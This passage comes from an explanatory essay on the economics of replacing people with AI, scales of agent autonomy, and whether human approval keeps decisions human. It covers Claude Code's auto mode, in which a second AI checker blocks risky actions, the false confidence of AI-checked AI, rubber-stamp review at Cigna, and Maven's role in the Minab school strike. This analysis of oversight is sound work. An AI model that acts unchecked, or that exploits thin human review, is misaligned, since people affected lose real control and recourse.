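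The rule assumes that costs are linear, so giving the system half of a task incurs half of its cost and half of its risk. It is therefore normally cheapest to give all of a single task to either the person or the system, and a tiny change in cost can switch the whole task from the person to the system. An organisation would mix the two only if their costs tied, if some human involvement were required, or if it had several tasks with different risks. The model also assumes that the task and the risks are fixed, and that completing the task is worth the same whoever does it. Banerjee and colleagues assume elsewhere that AI costs rise no faster with capability than wages rise with skill, but the rule does not need this.

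Given those assumptions, the rule is close to simple arithmetic and hard to dispute. Managers can use it as a reminder of what to count, since it is easy to compare only a salary with a software subscription. For decisions about people, the weakest assumption is that of equal benefit. An applicant may care about getting a hearing from someone who can understand an unusual story, but the formula omits this unless the organisation expects to lose money or reputation by withholding it. The model also omits how an organisation divides decision rights and accountability between people and AI. A system that leaves nobody answerable for its decisions therefore looks no worse than one with a named official in charge, unless somebody has added the difference to R′.

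### Working out what a mistake costs

Somebody had to work out the $200 loss used so far. That work is payoff judgement, the part of a decision that Agrawal and colleagues separate from prediction. In one of their examples, a bank checks card payments for fraud. It approves a payment if it is certain the payment is genuine, and refuses it if it is certain of fraud. If the bank is unsure, it also has to know how bad it would be to refuse a genuine payment or approve a fraudulent one.

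Suppose approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank $500 and refusing a genuine one costs it $20 in customer goodwill. The bank should refuse any payment with more than about a 4% chance of being fraudulent, because at that point the two expected losses are equal (0.038 × $500 ≈ 0.962 × $20). If a wrongful refusal instead costs $100, because an embarrassed customer is likely to close the account, the cut-off rises to about 17%. The fraud model could be identical in both cases, but someone at the bank chooses the cut-off that determines which customers have their payments refused.

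Their formal model shows why prediction can be worthless without this kind of judgement. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky action whose payoff could be higher or lower. The risky action's payoff depends on which of two situations has arisen, and the decision-maker doesn't know what it would be in either one without stopping to work it out.

As an example with invented numbers, a doctor is choosing between two treatments for a patient who has one of two equally likely conditions. The usual treatment is worth 50 in either case. A new treatment is worth 100 if its benefits outweigh its side effects for this patient and −20 if they don't, which may depend on the condition. Before thinking it through, the doctor considers these two outcomes equally likely for each condition.

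- With neither prediction nor judgement, the new treatment is worth 40 on average, so the doctor chooses the usual one and gets 50.
- With a perfect test for the condition but no judgement, the new treatment is still worth 40 on average. The doctor again gets 50, and the test has added nothing.
- With judgement but no test, there is a one in four chance that the new treatment is better for both conditions, in which case the doctor uses it and gets 100. Otherwise the doctor plays safe. The average is 62.5.
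- With both, the doctor learns the condition, weighs up the new treatment for that condition only, and uses it half the time. The average is 75.

Judgement takes time, and in the model this delay reduces the final figure. If it reduced the figure by more than a third, the doctor would do better to give the usual treatment at once. A test saves the doctor from thinking about a condition the patient doesn't have. Prediction and judgement therefore generally make each other more valuable in the model, except when judgement is so quick that the doctor would have considered both conditions anyway.

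Better prediction lets an organisation automate a decision only if someone already knows the best action in each situation and can write it down. In Agrawal and colleagues' account of self-driving cars, engineers could say fairly easily what a car should do when a child runs into the road, but they lacked a machine that could recognise the child.

One analysis divides situations into those common enough for someone to have worked out the best response, those that a machine can recognise but that still need human judgement, and those that it can't tell apart. Software can handle the first group by following the known response, and the situations nobody can tell apart by following a safe default, which is the best anyone can do there. People are left with the second group. This conflicts with the common belief that people will keep the most complex cases, since some of those may be so hard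 to interpret that a person has nothing useful to add.

Better prediction can first create work for human decision-makers and later help to remove it. Suppose an office has 100 cases, of which 60 have a known response, 25 need judgement and 15 get the default. If a better model recognises ten of the default cases, people have 35 cases to judge instead of 25. If managers then study those judgements and write rules that cover 20 of the cases, people are left with 15. How much work the rules remove depends on whether people's judgements are regular enough to write down.

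The model assumes that only people can work out payoffs. In 2018 its creators saw no way for AI to infer what people value, apart from some basic experiments in closed settings. That assumption now looks too strong, since a language model can read a file of complaints and suggest how much harm a wrongful refusal does. The suggestion may be poor, but so may many of the figures in a manager's business case.

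### When checking costs more than deciding

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that AI agents are acquiring human judgement, but that verification remains scarce, meaning people's capacity to check what an agent did and to take responsibility for it. They reject the view in a 2025 paper by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, which treats AI as a tool that people operate, with human judgement as the main limit on its value.

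Their argument compares two costs. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and on how long it takes for mistakes to show. The difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. They sort work into four zones:

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
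|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The paper uses this to explain why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread first. A user can tell within seconds whether a picture is good, but it takes much longer to find out whether an agent has managed a pension fund well.

Verification can become the limiting factor when a system replaces a person. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a reviewer costs $25 a case and reduces the system's error rate from 15% to 5%. The system and reviewer together cost $26 a case plus 5% of the loss from a mistake. That is always $14 cheaper than the person working alone, and cheaper than the unchecked system once a mistake costs more than $250. An organisation that bears only a quarter of the harm would not pay for the reviewer until the total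 harm exceeded $1,000. When the harm is between $250 and $1,000, leaving the system unchecked saves the organisation money but raises the total cost to everyone. Catalini and colleagues expect such unchecked use to spread and its risks to accumulate unnoticed.

Now suppose that the reviewer has to reconstruct the whole case to find a mistake, at a cost of $45. Checking then costs more than having a person decide the case from the start, so the reviewer is never worthwhile, and the organisation has to choose between the person and the unchecked system, however cheap the system becomes. Both versions generously assume that reviewers catch most mistakes.

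Catalini and colleagues call using a second AI system as the checker a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, because the two systems may miss the same errors. The warning is fair, but how far it applies depends on how similar the systems are and on what they check. A simple program that recalculates a carer's net pay has little in common with the language model that read the payslip, so it is less likely to make the same mistakes.

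The larger weakness in their argument is that an organisation can estimate how often a system is wrong without checking every case. It could check 400 cases chosen at random from 100,000. At $45 each, this would cost $18,000, or 18 cents for every case decided, and would estimate a 15% error rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. That is enough to decide whether the system is worth using. Finding the particular people among the other 99,600 whose cases went wrong would still be expensive. Sampling also requires someone to establish the right answer afterwards, which is impossible for a question such as whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. The limit they describe therefore holds for individual cases and for outcomes nobody can observe, but is much weaker for routine decisions with a clear answer.

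### When the saving is barely worth having

If each mistake costs $380, the person in the first example costs $59 a case and the system $58. Replacing the person saves the organisation $1 a case, but the person loses the work. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, which is just good enough for firms to adopt but saves them very little. In their models, it still slightly increases the economy's total output. Workers can still end up worse off, because machines take over their tasks (the displacement effect) and the productivity gain is too small to raise wages elsewhere.

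Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) find in *Immiserizing Automation* that so-so automation can also reduce total output if it replaces junior workers. In their model, people work for two periods, one when young and one when older. They can enter a career that requires them to do junior work before they can do better-paid senior work, or take a job in which experience makes no difference. A machine then becomes available that does the junior work slightly more cheaply than people do.

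Junior pay falls to match the cost of the machine. Senior pay rises because each senior has cheaper help and competition between firms passes the saving on to them. When the machine is only just worth using, the rise and the fall are equal. Suppose juniors earn $30,000, seniors earn $60,000, and the machine does junior work for 4% less. With the numbers from the paper's illustration, junior pay falls to $28,800 and senior pay rises to about $61,240. Total pay over the career is almost unchanged, but more of it comes late. If a worker starting out values a dollar of senior pay at 50 cents, the value of the career to that worker falls from $60,000 to about $59,420.

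Some people therefore choose the other job. They had found the two options about equally attractive, and because the career paid later, it must have paid more in total to attract them. Pay matches output in this model, so people who switch earn and produce less over their lives. Total output falls once enough people switch.

Output rises at first, while the economy still has all the seniors who trained before the machine arrived. It falls only when they retire and fewer people have the experience to replace them. A manager or minister who judged the change by its early results would therefore consider it a success. Current seniors also gain, because senior pay rises and they were juniors before junior pay fell. Any policy that prevented the fall in output would leave someone worse off, so the model alone does not show that a government should intervene.

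The result holds only if the saving is small and automation falls mainly on junior work. A large enough saving raises output, and automating senior work has the opposite effect on careers because it raises junior pay. When Asriyan and colleagues fitted the model to industrial robots in the United States, they estimated that robots could do 21% of junior tasks and 6% of senior ones. In the fitted model, cost savings of around 30% raised output by about 2.6%, roughly a quarter less than the 3.5% gain if nobody had been put off a career.

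They also compared American industries over several decades. Where robots threatened junior tasks more than senior ones, employment fell further, by about 10% for each standard deviation of difference, and the workforce grew older. This fits the model, although industries differ in many other ways that might affect employment. The figures may not hold for AI or office work, but the mechanism seems likely to matter there, because many of the people who handle difficult loans, claims or diagnoses learned by handling easy ones. Catalini and colleagues call this problem a "missing junior loop", in which automating entry-level work removes the training of the people who would later check the machines.

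A single organisation has reason to be suspicious of small savings. The system that cuts the cost of a case from $50 to $31 saves 38%, which could probably justify some harm to training, but a saving of $1 a case would not cover the cost of finding one experienced officer in ten years' time.

### When one task affects another

Replacing a person task by task, wherever the system is cheaper, works badly when the value of one task depends on how well someone does the others. The comparisons so far have mostly treated each task separately.

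In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production of this kind with his O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the quality of the whole is the product of the quality of its parts. Ten steps at 95% quality give 0.95 to the tenth power, or 0.60. Nine steps at 99% and one at 60% have almost the same average quality, 95.1%, but the weak step lowers the result to 0.55. Perfecting the other nine would only raise it to 0.60, whereas improving the weak step from 60% to 80% would raise it to 0.73.

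*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better, so even a machine that is worse than the worker can improve the result. In an invented example, a worker does four tasks at 80% quality each, which multiply to 0.41. A machine then takes over one task at 70%. If the worker uses the freed time to do the other three at 88%, the product rises to 0.48. If the organisation cuts the worker's hours instead, the other three stay at 80% and the product falls to 0.36.

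This also means that the value of automating one task depends on which others the organisation has automated. Firms may therefore automate several tasks at once, with long periods in which better technology leads to no further automation. Pay can rise for the people who remain, because their tasks now limit the quality of everything else. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task, overstate how many people AI will displace in jobs of this kind.

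Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI automates 90% of a job then everyone will do the other 10%. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents could spend the time on strategy, and a better and cheaper service might attract more clients. There may instead be less legal work and fewer lawyers. Gans thinks the outcome depends on demand, on whether people do the remaining work better when they can give it more attention, and on how firms redefine the job. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that when firms keep tasks bundled together, they can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated part.

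Workers' preferences can link tasks too. Employees know which tasks they like and their employer often doesn't, so a firm may use the mix of tasks it offers to get them to reveal this. According to *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025), when this gap in knowledge is serious enough, automating one task can make it more expensive to get people to do the others. An organisation that automates the pleasant parts of a job may therefore have to pay people more to do the unpleasant tasks that remain.

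These are reasons to replace less than a task-by-task comparison suggests, but *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to replace more. It models work as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person can check the result, repeating this until the result is right. AI can also do several consecutive steps in a chain, with a person checking only the last one. Longer chains fail more often because the AI has to succeed at every step, but each attempt needs only one check.

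Their main example has three steps, with costs measured in the worker's time:

| Step | Cost by hand | Cost of one AI attempt, with a check | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected cost with AI alone on this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the lowest-cost choice is to give the first two to the person and the third to AI, for a total cost of 35.4. If AI does all three in a chain, each attempt costs 4 to check and succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90, or about 26%, so it takes about 3.9 attempts on average, at a total cost of 15.6. The lowest-cost arrangement gives AI the second step, even though it fails there 70% of the time, because keeping a person on that step would break the chain and leave the expensive first step to be done by hand.

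The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues consider four steps, two of which AI does fairly well and two badly. If the two kinds alternate, the firm uses no AI and the work costs 28. If the two steps AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both with one check and the cost falls to about 24. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this by comparing lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand over research, slides and examples as one block of preparation, but a tutor does similar work in short bursts between a student's questions, so there is less to hand over at once.

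They also found signs of this pattern in records of how people use AI at work. AI does neighbouring steps together more often than expected by chance, and people are more likely to use it for a given step when they already use it for the steps on either side. The data show an association but can't establish that chaining caused it. For many occupations, they had to use a language model to put the tasks in order, although they got similar results from business processes that practitioners had documented.

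O-ring automation and task chaining both multiply probabilities, but failure has different consequences in each. A chain of ten steps that each have a 95% chance of success succeeds 60% of the time, so four in ten results go out wrong if nobody checks them. If someone checks only the final result, and the check is the only cost of a failed attempt, the organisation needs fewer than two checks on average per correct result, compared with more than ten if it checks every step separately.

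Chaining therefore depends on the final check revealing any earlier mistake, and on the organisation being able to try again before anyone suffers. Both assumptions are reasonable for a data report or for code that either runs or doesn't, but much less so for a decision about a carer's debt. An officer who checks only the final letter can see that it is polite and that the sums add up, but may not notice that an earlier step averaged the earnings over the wrong period. The mistake may not come to light until the carer appeals, and she may not know that she can.

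## How does autonomy differ from capability?

The same software has more autonomy in an office that checks only the last step of its work than in one that checks every step, although its capability is the same in both. Capability and autonomy are connected, because leaving a system unsupervised does more harm if it makes many mistakes. Researchers disagree about how close the connection is, partly because their scales of autonomy measure different things.

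### Ten levels and four stages

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation in a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. At level 1 a person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer lists the options, narrows them down to a few, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the levels differ in whether the person finds out afterwards. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

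A single step on this scale can matter a great deal. Suppose that, while the officer is on holiday, a program suggests stopping a carer's allowance. At level 5 the carer keeps getting paid until the officer returns, but at level 6 the payments stop, even though the program is equally accurate at both levels.

A single number poorly describes the autonomy of a system that does some parts of a job alone and leaves the rest to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. If a hospital let software collect and read every scan but left every treatment to a doctor, the software would be near the top of the scale for analysis and at the bottom for action.

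Some specialists in how people work with machines doubt that such models predict much. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by David Kaber, agree that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answers that simpler or more elaborate versions can deal with some of Kaber's concerns. The dispute is mainly about how well operators will perform with a given design, and the stages remain useful for describing how work is divided between people and machines.

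### One agent at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents by the role left to the user. To show that the level is a design choice, it uses a hypothetical agent with a fixed model and fixed tools for browsing the web, running code and writing documents. The user always asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

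| Level | User's role | How the work gets done | What the user can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. | Everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads the reports while the user analyses the data. | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
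| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the research, and asks which topics to explore and whether its references are reliable. | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but cannot take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a confirmation. | The user can approve, refuse or supply what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | The agent turns the request into a finished report. | The user can read a log and switch the agent off |

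When writing a report, a level 3 agent asks what the user wants from it, while a level 4 agent chooses a short document with bullet points and asks the user to confirm. In a benefits office, a level 3 agent would ask the officer what period to use when averaging a carer's earnings. A level 4 agent would average them over four weeks and ask for a signature. The officer has the final say in both cases but does much more of the thinking at level 3. Whether the signature amounts to a decision is a separate question.

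Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent's tools limit its agency. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching. An agent with dozens of tools has more agency, but it has less autonomy if it stops to ask for feedback before using them. An institution can therefore restrict a system by removing the tool that stops payments, or by keeping the tool and requiring an officer's approval each time.

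Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, draw a similar distinction using what they call efficacy, which combines an agent's ability to change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. A program that recommends trades has less efficacy than one that carries out trades worth millions of dollars. The same model could power both, so they expect its profile to vary hugely with its tools and setting. They think full autonomy is undesirable unless developers have contained the system's efficacy, limited its capabilities and made sure these serve human aims.

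The five levels of autonomy don't always show whether software has replaced a person, because Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a possible user. An agent that takes every instruction from a second agent would therefore be at level 1, the lowest level, even if no human ever saw the case. An institution has to look at all the agents together to find out how far people are involved.

The framework's proposed test of autonomy partly measures capability, which the framework was meant to keep separate. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is rated level 5. Otherwise the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches the target. The test can therefore give the same rating to an agent that fails the first round because it is too weak to do the tasks and one that fails because its developer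 made it wait for approval. A record of why each agent stopped would help to tell them apart.

### Rating ability and permission separately

Engineers at the oil company ExxonMobil avoid confusing capability with autonomy by giving every system two ratings. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what it is allowed to do from A1 to A5. They compare this to employment, where someone who is able to do a task alone may still need a manager's approval. Their table shows the highest permission level allowed for each capability level.

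| Capability | What the agent can do | Highest permission | What the permission covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Recognise patterns and return results | A1 | Doing one task when a person calls on it |
| C2 | Reason well enough to advise | A2 | Making suggestions that a person may act on |
| C3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that a person has defined | A3 | Acting under supervision, with approval or a way to undo or limit the harm |
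| C4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | A4 | Acting without supervision of each step, within goals and limits that people set |
| C5 | Monitor itself, adapt and run a whole operation | A5 | Making decisions within policies that the organisation has authorised |

One of their examples is a group of agents that finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. An engineer can ask it to "find and fix data gaps". One agent then looks for the gaps, another reads the job logs to find the cause, and a third starts a job to fill them. A supervising agent divides up the work.

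The first step is to rate the system's capability. Each agent alone is C3, but together the agents break a goal into steps and coordinate those steps, so the whole system is C4. It is not C5 because it does not continuously monitor itself and adapt.

The next step is to choose a permission, starting from the ceiling of A4 and moving down until the risk is acceptable. The company rejected A4 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data or introduce errors that nobody notices. At A3, a person approves the consequential repairs and can reverse them, and the results can be compared with data known to be correct. The company accepted that risk and deployed the system at A3. If A3 had also been too risky, the next option would have been A2, where the system recommends repairs and engineers carry them out. A system that is too risky even at A1 has to be redesigned.

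Zheng and colleagues think A2 would also have worked here, and that the company could move between the two levels as its confidence changes without re-rating the system's capability. Their other example, an assistant for oil field engineers, is rated C3 but may only advise. Engineers use it to work through about 20,000 field reports a year. Its conclusions often depend on engineering judgement, with no independent answer to check them against, and a bad choice of equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

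The framework's table never allows a weak system a high permission, but its text says that a less capable system may get "greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope". The two are consistent if the text means that a less capable system may have more freedom than a more capable one, since the table allows both a C3 system at A3 and a C4 system at A2. Even then, the table rules out many ordinary arrangements. For example, the score that orders the Carer's Allowance queue is C1 at best, so under the table it should run only when an officer calls on it, but it runs by itself.

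The cause seems to be that the permission levels combine supervision with scope. From A1 to A5, supervision decreases while the work grows from a single task to a whole organisation, so a system that does one tiny task with no supervision has no natural place on the scale. A ceiling based on capability is a sensible precaution for an agent with broad tools, but the right level for a narrow program depends mostly on how much risk is acceptable, and the ceiling could forbid something harmless. The framework's only published results so far are these two examples from the company that designed it, so there is no evidence yet on whether it leads to fewer accidents than a simpler procedure would.

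### Does more autonomy require more capability?

Other researchers tie autonomy more closely to capability. In *Position*, a paper on levels of AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) describe six levels of autonomy: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. They estimate how capable a system must be to "unlock" each level, meaning that people could successfully deploy and adopt it in that role. They think a fully autonomous agent will probably require either general AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence.

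*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks agents higher the less input users provide and the less of the code developers write. Its main warning is that people give up more control to agents higher on this scale. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), by contrast, defines its levels by how much people intervene in research, and recommends reporting autonomy separately from capability, reliability and risk.

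Morris and colleagues write that greater capability makes new arrangements possible but doesn't determine which one people choose, and that a lower level on their scale may be better for teaching, enjoyment, assessment or safety. For example, an examiner may want a learner to drive an ordinary car even when cars can drive themselves. Feng and colleagues are therefore a little unfair when they present Morris's scale as a rival to their own on the grounds that it reserves powerful systems for the higher levels.

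Morris and colleagues' claim that high autonomy needs high capability is too strong if it covers every kind of system. A spam filter works unsupervised, though it is nowhere near general intelligence. Morris and colleagues also give the example of a car that drives itself in all conditions, which they would class as a very good narrow system. Such a car could do without general intelligence because its task is narrow, although they would still want it to drive better than almost every human driver.

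People disagree about whether a fully autonomous system must be capable partly because they define "fully autonomous" differently. Under one definition, a fully autonomous agent acts in line with human aims without continuous oversight and knows when to consult people. Such an agent has to be capable, since knowing when to ask for help is itself a skill. A simpler definition requires only that no person is involved in individual cases, which can be true of a system that does the job badly.

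Their view is partly right, for an economic reason. In the earlier example, paying a reviewer $25 a case to cut a system's error rate from 15% to 5% was worthwhile if a mistake cost more than $250. If a better system has an error rate of 7% and the reviewer still reduces it to 5%, review prevents only two mistakes per hundred cases, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than $1,250. Greater capability therefore makes it reasonable to let a system decide without review in more cases, but only where mistakes cost little enough.

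### How much autonomy agents have in use

Most of these scales describe what a designer intends or what a company permits. Records of use show how much people actually leave to an agent. The most detailed records come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. Anthropic has an interest in the results, and the records mostly cover software development.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds, but the length exceeded by only one stretch in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

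As people gained experience with the agent, they seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted it more often, though, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. The agent also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

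Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. One reason was that the longest stretches the models worked on their own grew smoothly, without jumping when a new model came out. This suggests that something other than capability contributed, such as growing trust or more ambitious users. Another reason was an estimate by the evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's newest models at the time, could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours. This is weaker evidence, because the five hours measure how long a person would need, and the model succeeded at such tasks only half the time, which is probably too low a rate to leave it unsupervised.

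Anthropic's later study *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) fits the idea that autonomy varies from one stage of the work to another. A classifier listed the important decisions in about 400,000 sessions and judged who had made each one. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions by the agent. Novices' instructions led to about five and experts' to about 12, so the agent did more on its own for people who knew the subject better.

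How much autonomy a coding agent gets seems to depend more on the developer than on the type of programming task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents from various companies. They rated autonomy from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work, because people in the pilot had found the five roles from operator to observer hard to interpret. About half of the developers gave agents high autonomy in testing, compared with about a third in planning. But differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities only 2.1%. Some of the gap between developers could reflect the agents they used, since people with better agents have more reason to leave them alone. The developers were also volunteers describing their own habits, and 57% said they watch the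 agent's output and intervene when necessary.

The type of task matters more when the tasks come from different parts of life. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents. They were more willing to hand over travel and communication tasks than those involving physical or mental health. In their written answers, they often wanted AI to do much of a task while they kept some oversight or the final say.

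In August 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Code more autonomy by default. Until then, the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. A quarter of interactive sessions already began with approval requests turned off. Under the new default, which applied first to individual and team subscriptions, a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Approval requests return if the second system blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

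On the day of the change, a Claude Code user could have had the same model and tools as the day before, but far fewer decisions to make. Capability still mattered, because Anthropic justified the change with tests of how well the checker catches dangerous commands. Anthropic had to show that the agent and the checker together were at least as safe as the agent with a typical user clicking "approve", which is a much lower standard than being safe with no supervision.

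## Does a decision stay human if a person approves it?

A decision stays human only if the person who approves it could realistically have reached a different answer. If that person lacks the time, information or power to disagree, the system has taken over their role, even if the person still gives formal approval. A high approval rate doesn't prove that this has happened, since Claude Code users approved almost every action but still rejected many of the agent's plans.

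### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose a project. Some projects would be disastrous, so neither wants to pick one blindly. If the boss finds out which projects are good, the boss chooses. Otherwise the boss accepts the subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are close enough that accepting it is better than doing nothing.

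Suppose a benefits officer signs every decision but works out the answer independently in 10% of cases, and otherwise accepts a program's recommendation. If the program always has a recommendation ready, it determines 90% of the decisions. More generally, if a boss learns the answer with probability E and a subordinate with probability e, the subordinate has real authority in a share (1 − E) × e of cases.

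The boss in this model has good reason to accept a subordinate's proposal without checking it, because checking takes effort and an informed proposal is better than a guess. Aghion and Tirole expected subordinates to gain real authority when the boss is overloaded or the decision is urgent, and institutions often bring in software for the same reasons. The model fits software less well in one respect, because a program has no personal interests as a subordinate does. The aims that matter are those of the people who commissioned the program, such as meeting a savings target.

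### Trusting the machine

Automation bias can lead people to accept a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the system did not point it out. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task in which people watched gauges for events. People with a computer aid that usually alerted them to events noticed only 59% of the ones it missed, while people working without the aid noticed 97% of the same events.

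It is especially hard to keep officers from missing problems when software selects their cases, as in the Carer's Allowance queue, because they may never open the alerts at the bottom.

Expertise helps people resist a wrong recommendation, but only partly. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 40 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have been less careful than usual. But the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a system a hospital would buy, which gave the radiologists more chances to become suspicious.

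### Too many cases to check

An officer who needs ten minutes to read a file can check 42 cases in a seven-hour day. If the system sends 420 a day, nine in ten will get no real review, however conscientious the officer is.

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) describe an extreme example at the American health insurer Cigna in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. A program checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna would pay for with each diagnosis. It sent the mismatches to the company's doctors, who could reject them in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former Cigna doctors said they signed the rejections without opening the patients' files.

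Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the program speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures, and that nobody goes without care because the review takes place after treatment. That answers the charge that Cigna withheld treatment, but patients could still be left with a bill, and it does not explain how a doctor could judge in 1.2 seconds whether a test was medically necessary. The doctors had formal authority over every claim, but a list that someone at Cigna had written seems to have determined nearly all the outcomes. The software needed very little capability because it only matched codes.

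Some institutions now doubt that they have the resources for human reviewers. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back to staff. His conditions included minimal privileges for each agent, a good risk management framework and continuous monitoring of the networks and tools.

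Rojas was talking about agents in government IT, so his remark does not show that the department plans to decide farmers' claims without people. An official from US Customs and Border Protection at the same event favoured keeping humans in the loop. But Rojas's argument would apply just as well to a benefits office after job cuts. He at least made it openly, whereas an office that loses half its reviewers and still approves as many decisions as before has made a similar change without announcing it.

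### Missing information and the Maven system

More time does not help a reviewer who has only the information behind the recommendation. This limitation may have contributed to one of the deadliest American attacks on civilians in decades, although important facts are still in dispute.

The Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software, helps American forces combine intelligence and draw up lists of targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it helped the United States and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, because planners had prepared some targets beforehand and many people were working at once. However, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor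 that the time for reviewing targets is "exceedingly small".

One of the places hit that day was a primary school in the city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission concluded that two cruise missiles from an American airstrike hit the school and killed 157 people, including 123 children. Other counts differ slightly. The American military has not formally accepted responsibility, although the admiral in charge of the region testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

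The account of how the school became a target comes mainly from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg about the military's internal review. According to EconoTimes, they said that military records still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then recommended attacking it. Some staff trusted the recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes, and the specialists who assess the risk to civilians did not look at this site.

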